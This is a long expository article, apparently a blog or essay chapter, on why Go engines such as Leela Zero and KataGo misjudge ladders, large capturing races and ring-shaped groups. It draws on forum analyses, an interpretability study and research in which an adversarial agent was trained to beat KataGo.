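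xela tested each board from both sides. With White to move, the question was whether to start the ladder at G4. With G4 already played and Black to move, it was whether to run at F5. That made 28 searches, each with 2,000 visits. The table gives the main figures for three of the four tests. For the fourth, in which Black should run from the broken ladder, xela reported only which networks got it right.

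| Network | Blocks | Working ladder: prior on G4 | Working ladder: visits to Black's escape | Broken ladder: prior on G4 | Broken ladder: visits to G4 | Broken ladder: move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 1,977 | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 66 | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 189 | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 64 | 47% | 1,852 | G4 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 14 | 93% | 1,983 | G4 |
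| 173 | 20 | 78% | 29 | 82% | 1,943 | G4 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 0 | 3% | 4 | H3 |

On the working ladder, the prior on the correct capture, G4, rose from 28% in the smallest network to 97% in the largest. This rise does not show steady progress in understanding ladders, because in the first six networks the prior on G4 changed by at most five percentage points on the broken ladder, where the move is a blunder. Networks 157 and 173 even gave it a higher prior there. Their policies had learned to favour the capture without taking the far corner into account. Only network 258 separated the two boards, with a prior of 97% on the working ladder and 3% on the broken one.

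Network 45 failed both tests on the working ladder. It had trained on about a million and a half self-play games and could challenge dan-level amateurs, but as White it preferred C3 to the capture at G4. Its search often gave atari from the wrong side, so its 219 visits to G4 never reached the end of the ladder. When xela extended the search to a million visits, it still preferred C3, with 967,909 visits to G4's 13,831. As Black it ran from the working ladder. xela counts its answers on the broken ladder as correct, but it chose C3 as White on both boards, so those answers are not evidence that it had detected the breaker.

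Networks 57 and 91 passed all four tests by reading. On the broken ladder, 57 needed a little over 500 visits before it rated another move above G4. The value estimates in these small networks helped little during the search. At one point in its search of the working ladder, network 91 had Black play elsewhere at the end of the chase, when White could capture the entire chain on the next move. The network gave Black a 69% chance of winning in that position, then gave White 100% after the capture.

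The three middle networks, 116, 157 and 173, were stronger players but failed on the broken ladder. xela traced the error in network 116. After White's G4, its policy gave Black's escape only a 6% probability, behind two corner invasions at 40% and 31%, so the escape got 34 visits. The search followed the ladder about halfway across the board, well short of Q16. The network still put White's chances at 79% there, and the search used its remaining visits elsewhere.

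A weaker policy would have left more visits for the escape, as network 57's did. Training had made the middle networks good enough to discard most bad moves quickly, but not to tell when the distant stone made a bad move good. xela also noticed that once Black had run, the policy often strongly favoured running again. xela thinks this is probably because strong players don't start bad ladders. In self-play games, a player who has already run once usually had good reason to, so the network learns to keep running.

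Network 258 answered correctly on both boards with almost no search. It gave no visits to Black's escape from the working ladder and four to White's capture in the broken one.

These results come from two boards, with one corner shape and one ladder direction. They also don't show whether size or longer training made the difference, because the later networks were larger and had trained longer. The two boards differ in more than the breaker, since the other corners have stones of opposite colours. Uberdude pointed out that network 258 might have learned only that such ladders favour Black when Black has a stone in the upper right. He proposed moving the breaker sideways one point at a time until it no longer worked, to see whether the network's reading changed. xela liked the idea, but *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020) ends after twelve posts without that test.

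### Three visits out of 1.3 million

Dave Sigaty, another user in xela's thread, soon found a case that a later network got badly wrong. He took the board with the working ladder, let White capture at G4 and looked at network 266's search. In its first 100,000 visits, the search never tried the escape at F5, which was reasonable because the escape failed.

Sigaty then broke the ladder by adding a black stone at P15, a point White would need for its chasing stones. White's simplest remedy was to play F5, capturing the black stone in the ladder. The search at first alternated between F5 and Q14, a local answer to the new stone that does not repair the ladder. By about 100,000 visits it had settled on Q14. It still chose Q14 after 1.3 million visits, only three of which had examined Black's escape.

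When he played the escape on the board himself, the search began to work out the ladder, and White's win rate fell within 2,000 visits. The engine could therefore evaluate the escape, but it hardly ever searched the move because its policy gave it so little probability, as expected from the selection formula. The extra visits may even have made the result worse, because the search had considered the correct move early on and then dropped it.

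KataGo 1.3.3 with a 15-block network handled the same position in 252 visits, three of them on Q14. KataGo receives the result of a ladder as part of its input, so this was not an equal test of reading skill.

Sigaty's and xela's results come from different networks and positions, so they do not contradict each other. Together they show that a very confident policy can help or hurt. Network 258 saved computation by ignoring a hopeless escape, but network 266 ignored an escape in the same corner after a stone on the far side of the board had made it work. xela concluded that the policy overrides everything else.

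### Opposite habits in Leela Zero and ELF

Uberdude recalled that around the time of network 157, Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working and so misplayed broken ones, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as broken and misplayed working ones. xela's table is consistent with the claim about Leela Zero, since networks 116, 157 and 173 started the ladder on both boards. The claim about ELF rests on users' impressions, as nobody in these threads counted its errors.

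Self-play can leave an engine with either of two habits in handling ladders. In MikeKyle's thread, moha reasoned that an engine unable to judge ladders could learn to avoid them as dangerous, as ELF was said to have done, or to rate them all as promising. In the second case, the search would check every ladder near the current position and play only those that worked, but it would not have enough visits to check the ones deeper in the tree. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, kwhyte expected the second habit to come first, reasoning that running from a working ladder loses more than chasing in a broken one.

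moha also blamed the way Leela Zero tested new networks. The project abandoned a test match once the early results favoured one side strongly enough. Games decided by an early ladder finished sooner than others and so had more influence on which network passed. According to moha, Leela Zero's preference even swung back and forth for a time, perhaps depending on whether the latest network had seen more ladders succeed or fail. This is a plausible account from an observer, without measurements behind it.

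Two engines built on nearly the same method erred in opposite directions, which suggests that the method does not bias engines toward one particular answer. A network that cannot connect the start of a ladder to its end can only learn how often ladders succeed in its own games, and that rate depends on how its earlier versions played.

### A ladder-breaker signal inside Leela Zero

In March 2023, Haoxing Du published *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which looked for the parts of a 40-block Leela Zero network that detect ladder breakers. The study examined only the policy, without search.

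Du built 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder against White. The boards in each pair differed only in whether White had a stone breaking the ladder. The network gave the continuing move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it, so the policy did respond to the distant stone on these boards.

To find out where the response came from, Du used activation patching. A network processes a board in layers, and each layer produces a stack of 19-by-19 grids of numbers called channels. Du ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced the numbers in selected channels with those from the matching board that had one. If the probability of the ladder move then dropped, those channels carried information about the breaker. Du measured the effect as

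effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where L is the logarithm of the move's probability. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that the network behaved as if the breaker were really there.

Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. The network has 256 channels in each of its 40 layers, but changing 1,805 numbers in channel 118 was enough to reverse most of the network's judgement.

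The signal also appeared about as early as it could. Information can travel at most two points per layer, so in Du's example it needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move. By then, the channel already differed sharply between the two boards.

Channel 118 seems to indicate whether a stone lies in the relevant diagonal region, and later layers combine this with other information about the fight. The channel does not detect ladders themselves. When Du moved one stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same. It also covers only ladders running from upper right to lower left. Two of Du's collaborators found similar signals for the other three directions, also in early layers. A convolutional network does not automatically treat rotated boards as equivalent, so it has to learn each direction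 separately.

How the network computes the signal is much less clear. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that contribute to it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the ladder effect. The information therefore passes through the small set of components, while the calculation that produces it is spread widely across the network.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives some support to xela's finding that a large network can judge a ladder without reading it. But Du used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse. Du suspected that long ladders were too rare in training, since players rarely play one out in a real game. In the published example, the breaker was also closer to the fight than Sigaty's stone at P15. Both results would fit a detector that works at moderate distances, though nobody has tested network 266 this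 way.

### KataGo's built-in ladder reader

Wu addressed ladders more directly in KataGo by using a hand-written routine to read the ladders on the board and giving the network the results as part of its input. For this purpose, Wu defines a ladder as a situation in which one side can force a capture through consecutive ataris.

The 2019 version of KataGo has four input grids for ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture, on the current board and on the boards one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks each point where a move would catch an opposing group in a ladder. It would mark G4 on xela's first board but not on the second, where Black has Q16.

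This deals with both difficulties Wu described. The network no longer has to carry information across the board, because the answer appears beside the stones in question. The search also doesn't have to re-solve the ladder in each variation, because the routine gives a new answer for every position the network evaluates.

Ladder inputs were older than KataGo. dfan recalled in MikeKyle's thread that the original AlphaGo had two, which DeepMind removed from AlphaGo Zero to show that an engine could reach the top without hand-made knowledge. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed AlphaGo Zero partly to confirm DeepMind's result, and in that sense their developers had accepted the trouble with ladders.

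Wu measured what the hand-made inputs contributed to training by removing the ladder inputs together with the liberty counts, some other Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing. After about two days of training, this version was 161 Elo points weaker than the full one, and it had needed about 1.55 times as much training as the full one to get that strong. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder inputs, so the evidence for those is Wu's observation that with them the engine, as far as he could tell, never misplayed common ladders and judged the tactics around them well.

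Wu also reported a drawback. Occasionally a player should chase a broken ladder across the board, because the forced moves build a line of stones that captures a different group at the far end. Lee Sedol, one of the best Korean professionals, drew attention with such a game, and Wu mentions another involving the Chinese program Fine Art. In these positions the player has to run the ladder, because a single stone at the far end does not achieve the same thing.

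The ladder inputs correctly mark the chase as failing. An engine that has them has learned that failed chases are nearly always bad, so it gives the move few visits and may never reach the distant capture that justifies it. An engine without the inputs lacks this signal and is more likely to read the ladder out. Wu accepted this drawback because, by his estimate, normal ladders are easily a hundred times more common. He hoped later research would find a way to handle both kinds.

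### What the ladder inputs leave unsolved

*Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude* shows another gap, in a February 2020 position that xela took from a fast game by Leela Zero's network 195. The network started a ladder at N10 with about 3,000 visits per move, and Uberdude found that it needed 11,000 to detect that the ladder was broken. At first this looked like another ordinary ladder mistake.

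White can make the ladder work by cutting at G2, which threatens Black's corner and places a stone that helps the chase. Wu found that White should run the ladder for two steps before cutting, though one or three steps were almost as good. If White runs the whole ladder first, White loses more from the chase than the corner is worth. In xela's analysis with KataGo, Black then wins 92% of the time.

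KataGo 1.3.2, with the newest published 20-block network, did not find this by itself. Even after White had run two steps, the policy gave G2 a probability below 0.1%. The search first examined the move after about 15,000 visits, then immediately rated it correctly as good. Leela Zero's network 258, which has no ladder inputs, found the cut after about 10,000 visits. KataGo's inputs correctly describe the ladder on the current board, but they do not mark moves elsewhere that would change the result.

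The case also shows how a good move can be counted as an engine error. If Black sees the cut coming, the best reply to N10 is to give up the stone immediately, which leaves White slightly ahead. So N10, which Uberdude had put down to a ladder delusion, was a good move, even though network 195 missed the reason for it and did not follow it up properly.

*KataGo Ladder Blindness*, posted by sunshower in December 2021, describes a much later KataGo network, b40c256-s1049, that proposed a losing move even after more than 500,000 visits. It was the highest-rated 40-block network of the time. Around June, sunshower had first seen the position in a game between KataGo and Leela Zero, and had waited to see whether further training would correct the mistake, but it did not. An older network, b40c256x2-s509, the last from before volunteers took over the training, had no difficulty with the position.

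KataGo's mistaken move relied on a ladder that would appear only several moves later, and Black noticed only then that it didn't work. Wu replied that the engine was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". The ladder inputs cannot mark a ladder before it exists. They do apply once the search reaches it, but Wu's description suggests that the difficulty was in the tactic around the ladder, not in following the diagonal.

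Wu's label is reasonable, though the case is borderline. The error persisted at a very large search budget and in networks from across several months. But sunshower supplied only one position, without variants to show that KataGo failed on a recognisable kind of ladder, and no one established that weaker players would reliably see the breaker.

sunshower also asked whether continued training might introduce new blind spots. The older network's success shows that KataGo could lose a correct answer as it became stronger overall. With one position, it is impossible to say whether the newer networks had forgotten something general about ladders or had merely come to misjudge this fight. Wu said he would see whether the position could serve as a training sample.

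## Liberty counts and large capturing races

A large capturing race differs from a ladder, in which the groups are small and a distant stone decides the result. In the race, the points that matter all touch the two groups, but the groups may stretch across half the board. Leela Zero sometimes appeared to miss that a huge group was one move from capture, a mistake few club players would make.

### Counting a race

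In a capturing race, or semeai in Japanese, two opposing groups are cut off from help, neither has two eyes, and each has to capture the other to survive. Nordic Go Dojo's *Semeai 101* begins with the simplest case, where both groups have four liberties and whoever starts filling the other's liberties wins. Most races in real games also have shared liberties, empty points that touch both groups. The position below has one shared liberty, at D1. X is Black, O is White, and the stones around the outside belong to safe groups.

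```
6  . O O O X X X .
5  . O . X O . X .
4  . O . X O . X .
3  . O . X O . X .
2  . O X X O X X .
1  . O X . O X . .
   A B C D E F G H
```

The black group in the race has six stones, on C1, C2 and D2 to D5. Its outside liberties are C3, C4 and C5. The white group has five stones, on E1 to E5, with outside liberties at F3, F4 and F5. Counting D1, each side has four liberties. If Black moves first, the race goes like this:

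1. Black plays F3 and White plays C3.
2. Black plays F4 and White plays C4.
3. Black plays F5, which leaves White only D1. White plays C5, which leaves Black only D1.
4. Black plays D1 and captures the five white stones.

White can't play D1 in step 3, because that would fill White's own last liberty while Black still had a liberty at C5. If White starts the race, the same sequence works with the colours reversed, and Black loses six stones.

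Now suppose it is Black's turn and Black counts five liberties for the black group instead of four. With five liberties against four, Black would win the race even if White moved first, so Black plays a valuable move elsewhere. White then plays C3 and wins a race that Black could have won by moving first. In a race with thirty stones on each side, this mistake would usually decide the game.

A capturing race can end without a capture when the groups share two or more liberties. If both groups run out of outside liberties with two shared ones left, neither player can fill one without going into atari, so both groups stay on the board, a result called seki. For groups without eyes and with s shared liberties, where s is at least 1, the player who moves first can capture only with at least s − 1 more outside liberties than the opponent. Groups with eyes require further rules. In *Race to Capture*,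 Müller began a formal theory of such races and derived an algorithm for the basic types, which did well in tests against top Go programs.

### Fighting liberties

These counts assume that a player can fill each liberty with one move, which is often false. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *About Ko in a Semeai Between Two One-Eyed Groups* (2012), from a site about a famous old problem decided by an enormous race, describes a black group with a large eye and eight liberties. White has to play stones inside the eye to fill it, and Black gains time by capturing two of them, so White needs nine moves. A count can also be too high. In one exercise from the tutorial *capturing races*, Black's group seems to need eight moves to capture but needs only seven. White first sacrifices a stone, which loses no time because Black has to respond.

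David Wu uses "fighting liberties" to mean the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. In his example, a group has two literal liberties, one of them an eye. If the attacker plays on the other liberty immediately, the attacking stone is itself in atari, so the attacker has to connect first. The capture therefore takes three moves, and the group has three fighting liberties.

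A group's number of fighting liberties can depend on which opposing group it is racing. Wu says a group might have four fighting liberties against one opponent and six against another, because some of the preparatory moves are only necessary in one of the fights. The number may not be a whole number if there is a ko, a shape in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules didn't forbid immediate recapture.

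Wu expects a trained network to estimate something like fighting liberties rather than count literal ones, because fighting liberties decide games. This is a strong player's judgement, not a measurement, but it makes the network's errors less surprising. Fighting liberties have no exact definition, so the network has no simple counting rule to learn.

### Why large groups are harder

Leela Zero's input shows where the stones are but not which ones form a group. The network has to compute this in its convolutional layers, which pass information only between neighbouring points. If a group's only remaining liberty is at one end, information about that liberty has to pass from stone to stone along the group to reach the other end. The network also has to keep this separate from information about nearby unconnected groups of the same colour.

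Another difficulty is counting each liberty only once. In the diagram, C3 and D1 each touch two stones of the black group, so adding up the empty points next to each stone gives six, although the group has only four liberties. A network can learn the right corrections for the compact shapes that appear in almost every game, but a forty-stone group has far too many possible shapes for the network to learn them one at a time. Wu wrote on Life in 19x19 that networks have trouble counting liberties only on large groups, which often have arms sticking out like a sea urchin's spines.

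In early 2018, before KataGo, Wu tested several network designs on records of human games. In one test position, a group had lost an eye and needed to make another one elsewhere to live. An ordinary small network found the move when it was close to the lost eye, but not when it was further away than the layers could carry the information. Wu then added a layer that took the highest value in a connected chain and gave it to every stone in the chain. With this layer, the network found the move at any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected.

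Wu also tried dilated convolutions, which combine points two or three spaces apart instead of adjacent ones. In a capturing race, an ordinary five-block network did not respond when the opponent filled a distant liberty, but a five-block network with dilated convolutions did. Wu tested only a few positions, but the results are good evidence that network design contributes to these errors, because he changed the design and not the kind of games the networks trained on.

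However, better judgement of large groups hardly affected game results. The network with the chain layer won 292 of 600 games against the version without it, slightly less than half. Wu did not know whether such positions were too rare to matter or the new layer had made the network worse at something else. Either way, a network can misjudge large groups and still win about as often. Training therefore does little to correct a rule of thumb that works for nearly every group but fails badly on a few.

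Limited reach can't fully explain Leela Zero's blind spots in large capturing races, because its later networks had enough layers for information to cross the board several times. Wu suggested that a network's usable depth grows more slowly than its number of layers, which would make long-distance effects slow to learn even for a network that could in principle represent them.

### Large groups in atari

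Issue 877 on Leela Zero's GitHub page contains positions in which the engine could not detect that a large group was in atari, or that a move would put it in atari. Wu cites them as a sign that the networks have not learned a general method of counting liberties. He thinks they have learned many overlapping heuristics that nearly always work, with gaps in rare cases that did not need correcting during training.

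Wang and colleagues describe the same fault in their list of known engine failures, which draws largely on discussions with Wu. Engines occasionally miss a capture that they or their opponent can make on the next move. The known examples involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would easily judge correctly.

Unlike a ladder, this doesn't require the search to read forty moves ahead. Once the search tries the capture, the network evaluates a position without the captured stones. One visit can be enough to expose the error, unless a low policy probability keeps the search from trying the capture. Neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues say which Leela Zero networks failed or how many visits they had, so the examples show that the networks misjudged these groups, but not how much search would have corrected the error.

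Users have also seen engines handle races well. In *LeelaZero adventures on Fox*, Uberdude followed a game by the second version of ELF OpenGo in which White could connect at either S11 or T11. The choice affected a capturing race after a later forcing move, and ELF found the right connection immediately.

### Network 203 fills its own liberty

On 11 February 2019, a 2-dan amateur posted a game between Leela Zero's network 203 and the engine PhoenixGo in the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019). Leela Zero played White and gave a two-stone handicap. It estimated its winning chances as high as 90%, but its preferred move was an atari that filled one of its own liberties. After Black answered, White would need another move to stop Black from using a stone that had seemed dead. Leela Zero still did not detect the danger when the user raised the search to 10,000 visits.

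The two replies offered three explanations. Bill Spight suggested that Leela Zero had never met this kind of local emergency in training, or had met it and misplayed it for both sides, and so would not treat the position as urgent or read it deeply enough. This fits the way errors shared by both copies survive self-play. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody in the thread played Black's punishing move to see whether the evaluation dropped.

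Spight also proposed that Leela Zero values every move as if the opponent were free to ignore it. White gains a lot if Black ignores the atari, so the atari looks attractive. A human knows that Black will answer, values the exchange at a point or two at most, and sees no reason to play it yet. Spight's proposal might describe a bias in the network's output before search, but it is a poor explanation for an error that remains after 10,000 visits, because the search includes Black's replies and spends most of its visits on those that seem best for Black.

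In the other reply, a user called jaca wrote that Leela Zero could read the sequence but ignored it because the margin of a win doesn't matter. Leela Zero does learn only from wins and losses, so its training doesn't reward it for protecting points it doesn't need. If White was still winning after Black's punishing move, the atari was harmless and jaca was right. The original poster thought the danger was real but gave no evaluation of the position after that move. jaca also claimed that Leela Zero will always play a move if it can because it has no concept of passing. That is wrong, since its training records include the share of search visits that went to passing.

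The evidence that this is a blind spot is weak, because it comes from one position and 10,000 visits is not a very large search. Leela Zero's network 195 needed 11,000 visits to find that its ladder was broken. Spight asked in Uberdude's thread whether such mistakes were specific blind spots or a horizon effect, where the punishment lies deeper than the search has reached. He had seen beginner-level errors from Leela 11, Pascutto's earlier program, particularly near the end of the game as the players filled the neutral points between their territories. Those points are often the last outside liberties of large groups, so filling them can make a defensive move necessary elsewhere. Spight thought the program was sometimes relying on its opponent to make a mistake, but that this could not explain all of the errors.

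Uberdude describes a similar mistake by the second version of ELF in another game. Late in the game, the search rated an atari at E11 and a move at B2 almost equally, and Uberdude played the atari. Black had a strong reply at E1, which the search had missed but rated as strong once it was on the board. Uberdude got a different result when he reran the analysis later, which suggests that the mistake came from chance in the search rather than a fixed gap in ELF's judgement.

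### KataGo's liberty inputs

KataGo uses a conventional routine, not its neural network, to count the liberties of every group. Wu gives the network three input grids that mark the stones in groups with one, two or three liberties. Every stone in a group gets the same mark, so a stone at one end of a sixty-stone chain is marked as in atari even if the chain's last liberty is at the other end.

Wu reported that, as far as he could tell, an engine with these inputs no longer has blind spots caused by shortages of liberties. He added that it can still miss clever tactical moves or misjudge whether a group is alive. He did not publish error counts with and without the inputs, and his experiment on KataGo's hand-made inputs did not isolate the effect of these particular ones. Wang and colleagues say only that the inputs mitigate the problem.

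These grids mark only groups with three or fewer liberties, so groups with four and fourteen liberties look the same in them. In the example race, neither group has a mark until Black's first move reduces White to three liberties. In a race between groups with ten liberties each, the first mark appears after the thirteenth move. Before that, the network has to estimate who is ahead, or the search has to play out enough of the race for the marks to appear.

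The inputs also count only literal liberties. They don't show that an attacker needs a preparatory move, or that filling a large eye will take more moves than it has empty points. KataGo has two further grids for areas that are provably safe even if the opponent plays any number of moves in a row, but many groups that are alive in practice don't meet this condition. In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu said that large capturing races can be hard for engines. He regarded this as separate from their trouble with ring-shaped groups, whose liberties he believes a network may count several times.

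A trained adversary later found liberty shortages that KataGo's network mishandled. Wang and colleagues had a strong Go player examine games from different stages of the adversary's training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat Latest, which has the liberty inputs, when Latest played without search and with a rule against passing too early. The adversary gave up most of the board and got KataGo to form a huge group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with kos and with single stones in atari. Most of the targeted groups were not rings.

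KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, after which the adversary captured everything. One likely reason is that the liberty inputs, like those for ladders, describe only the current board. They show that the group has two liberties, but not that the connecting move will leave it with one. A search that tries the move gets new inputs, which show the whole group in atari. This would explain why the adversary at that stage won almost no games against the same network with 4,096 visits. On this evidence, Wu's statement is fairly accurate for KataGo with a normal search, but not for the network on its own.

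An older, weaker KataGo network, cp39, became harder to beat as the adversary developed this strategy. When far ahead, cp39 made more defensive moves, including unnecessary captures of stones in atari, and some of these happened to save the large group. Wang and colleagues don't think cp39 was better at detecting the danger.

### A simple connection that KataGo misses

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which the survival of a large white group on the right side of the board depends on a long series of connections. Black has several columns of stones with gaps between them, and it is Black's turn. If Black connects all the columns, they surround the white group, and Black can capture it and win the game.

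Black can always connect the columns by treating the two empty spaces in each gap as a pair. If White plays in one, Black plays in the other and connects the two columns. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two columns that are still separate. White can break through only by taking both spaces in the same gap, which this rule prevents. A human can follow the rule without deep reading, but KataGo lost 40% of the games it played as Black against a copy of itself.

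Wang and colleagues conjecture that the problem is having to play for a long time without a single mistake. They compare the position to cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a program must cross a grid along the edge of a cliff and one wrong step brings a large penalty. Even if Black answers each challenge correctly 95% of the time, Black will get ten challenges in a row right in only about 60% of games.

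That doesn't explain why KataGo would fail to answer a challenge in the first place. Connecting two columns on one side of the board may look like a small local gain unless the network links it to the fate of the white group on the other side. If so, the failure comes partly from the same difficulty with long-distance information that makes liberties hard to count. The position also looks nothing like one from an ordinary game, so KataGo has probably trained very little on similar positions.

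The 40% figure does not measure how often Black makes a mistake, because White is also KataGo and may fail to punish one. An opponent that deliberately tested every gap might win more often. Wang and colleagues do not give the network or the number of visits with the result, so it is unclear whether more search would help. Their conjecture could be tested by building versions with fewer gaps, where it predicts that Black should lose less often. If Black still lost about as many games with only two or three gaps, the length of the sequence could not be the main cause.

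## Rings of stones that engines judge safe

Most large groups in Go branch like a tree. Occasionally a group connects back to itself, forming a closed ring around enemy stones. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo tend to rate such a ring as almost impossible to capture, even when it has no eyes and few liberties. An opponent who knows about this error can set up such a ring in nearly every game.

### One game from opening to capture

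Wang and colleagues analysed a typical game between their trained adversary, playing White, and the KataGo network Latest, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move. By move 9, White had played several poor moves, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would also have preferred Black's position.

At move 20, White began building a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. Black surrounded it, and by normal judgement the four stones were dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to Black. The team's Go expert suspects this helps White later, because KataGo often ignores moves in an area where it is already strong.

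Starting at move 74, White took more than a hundred moves to encircle the surrounding Black stones. Meanwhile, those stones closed into a ring, cut off from Black's other groups. At this stage a human sees that the ring is in danger and has to make two eyes, break out or capture some of the stones around it. Until White's move 189, Black had simple ways to save the ring, which someone who had played for only a few months might have found, but Black played elsewhere. The game went on for another 109 moves after that, with no chance of Black recovering.

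In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one randomly selected game, it swung sharply between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a predicted loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

### A known misjudgement and an accidental discovery

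David Wu already knew that engines misjudge rings of stones. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalled testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on them a couple of years earlier. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 explainer, he said he had also seen the error in MiniGo, another independent copy of DeepMind's method. With KataGo, that made four separately trained engines. But nobody had shown that an opponent could reliably produce these positions in a real game.

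Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness when they began. They started the project after one of them, Michael Dennis, constructed a position that KataGo handled badly. They then trained an agent to look for faults by itself. It first found a different trick, which made KataGo pass too soon.

In one attack on KataGo, the adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and puts a few stones inside KataGo's area. The adversary then passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, explains why KataGo loses. Under the computer rules used, an empty region belongs to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The adversary's scattered stones therefore make most of KataGo's area neutral, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

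This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average but went on to lose by 86. An older KataGo network, cp127, playing without search, lost every game even to an opponent that played random legal moves.

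Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness, since two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead. But KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for more human-like passing. A better reason to discount the trick is that it fails the test of persisting at normal search budgets. With 8 visits, Latest lost only about 15% of games to the standard version of the adversary, and with 32 or more the trick stopped working.

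Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by modifying KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was provably its own. The modified version beat the passing adversary in all 1,000 test games and was about as strong as the original against ordinary play. But in a seki, it sometimes had to make a losing move because the change prevented it from passing. Another of the team's adversaries learned to exploit this fault, though it lost to the unmodified program.

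The team then trained a new adversary from scratch against the modified KataGo. This one learned to build rings.

### Training an agent to beat one opponent

The adversary learns much like a self-play engine, but it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trains only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's would teach it to imitate KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position to get its policy and value, but the method did not use the network's weights.

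Its network is small, with six blocks compared to Latest's 40, and starts with random settings. At first it loses nearly every game to a strong opponent. It can still learn something from these losses because, like KataGo, it also trains to predict details such as who will own each point.

The researchers strengthened the adversary's opponent in 28 steps. Training began against cp39, an early KataGo network, playing without search. After the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, 50% in the early steps and 75% later, it faced a stronger network. Once it reached Latest, the researchers gradually raised that network's search visits to 131,072.

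The adversary also needs a search that predicts KataGo's replies. An ordinary engine searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does, which would be a bad assumption here. The adversary's search tree uses the usual selection formula on the adversary's turns and draws a move from KataGo's policy probabilities on KataGo's turns. The search therefore looks for moves that work against KataGo, including moves that a better opponent would punish.

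This is an accurate model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. Running a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree is more accurate, but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Simulating a smaller search seems to help. In 50 games against Latest at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, including five in which it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When the researchers replayed those five positions with some KataGo search in the model, the adversary found the right move in all of them. One or two needed only 10 simulated visits, and the hardest needed 100,000.

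The adversary learned the ring strategy gradually. At about 220 million training steps it was mainly using the attack on groups short of liberties, and by about 270 million it had mostly switched to rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. By then it had begun to produce rings that were doomed several moves before capture, which made the danger harder for a search to find.

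The final adversary trained for 545 million steps on about a million games, compared with 56.6 million games for Latest. Its training used 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the estimated minimum for KataGo. The share of computing is much larger than the share of games because KataGo searched so heavily in the later stages of the adversary's training.

### Results against the original network

The table gives the final adversary's results with 600 visits per move. "Pass rule" means the modified KataGo that cannot pass early.

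| Version of Latest | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pass rule | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With pass rule | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results are similar with and without the pass rule, so the wins do not depend on it. The last two figures are less certain. With 50 games, a 72% result is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% could be chance. Wang and colleagues also ran these long searches on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken an engine for a given number of visits. KataGo with 10 million visits on one thread might do somewhat better, but the games would take far too long.

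Strange play alone does not explain the wins. The researchers also tried simple scripted opponents that played at random, along the edge, in a spiral or by mirroring KataGo's moves. None did well against Latest once it had at least 4 visits. The ring also needs space, as the adversary set up rings and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

To see what search can correct, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

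But the final adversary had trained against much more search, and its traps were deeper. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the earliest possible capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 games from the earlier set. The expert also selected five positions from losses at a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits on each.

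A search of that size can easily reach eight moves deep if it explores the right line, but most of the extra visits go to other moves because the policy and value both rate the ring as safe. The same thing happened in the earlier example of a refutation that the value also misjudged.

The win rates probably understate how often KataGo misjudges rings. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost, and all ten contained a ring or a near-ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured it at once or on its next turn with correct play, but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, but often with moves that would have been natural for finishing a won game, so those wins don't show that it had detected the danger.

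### Beginners beat the adversary

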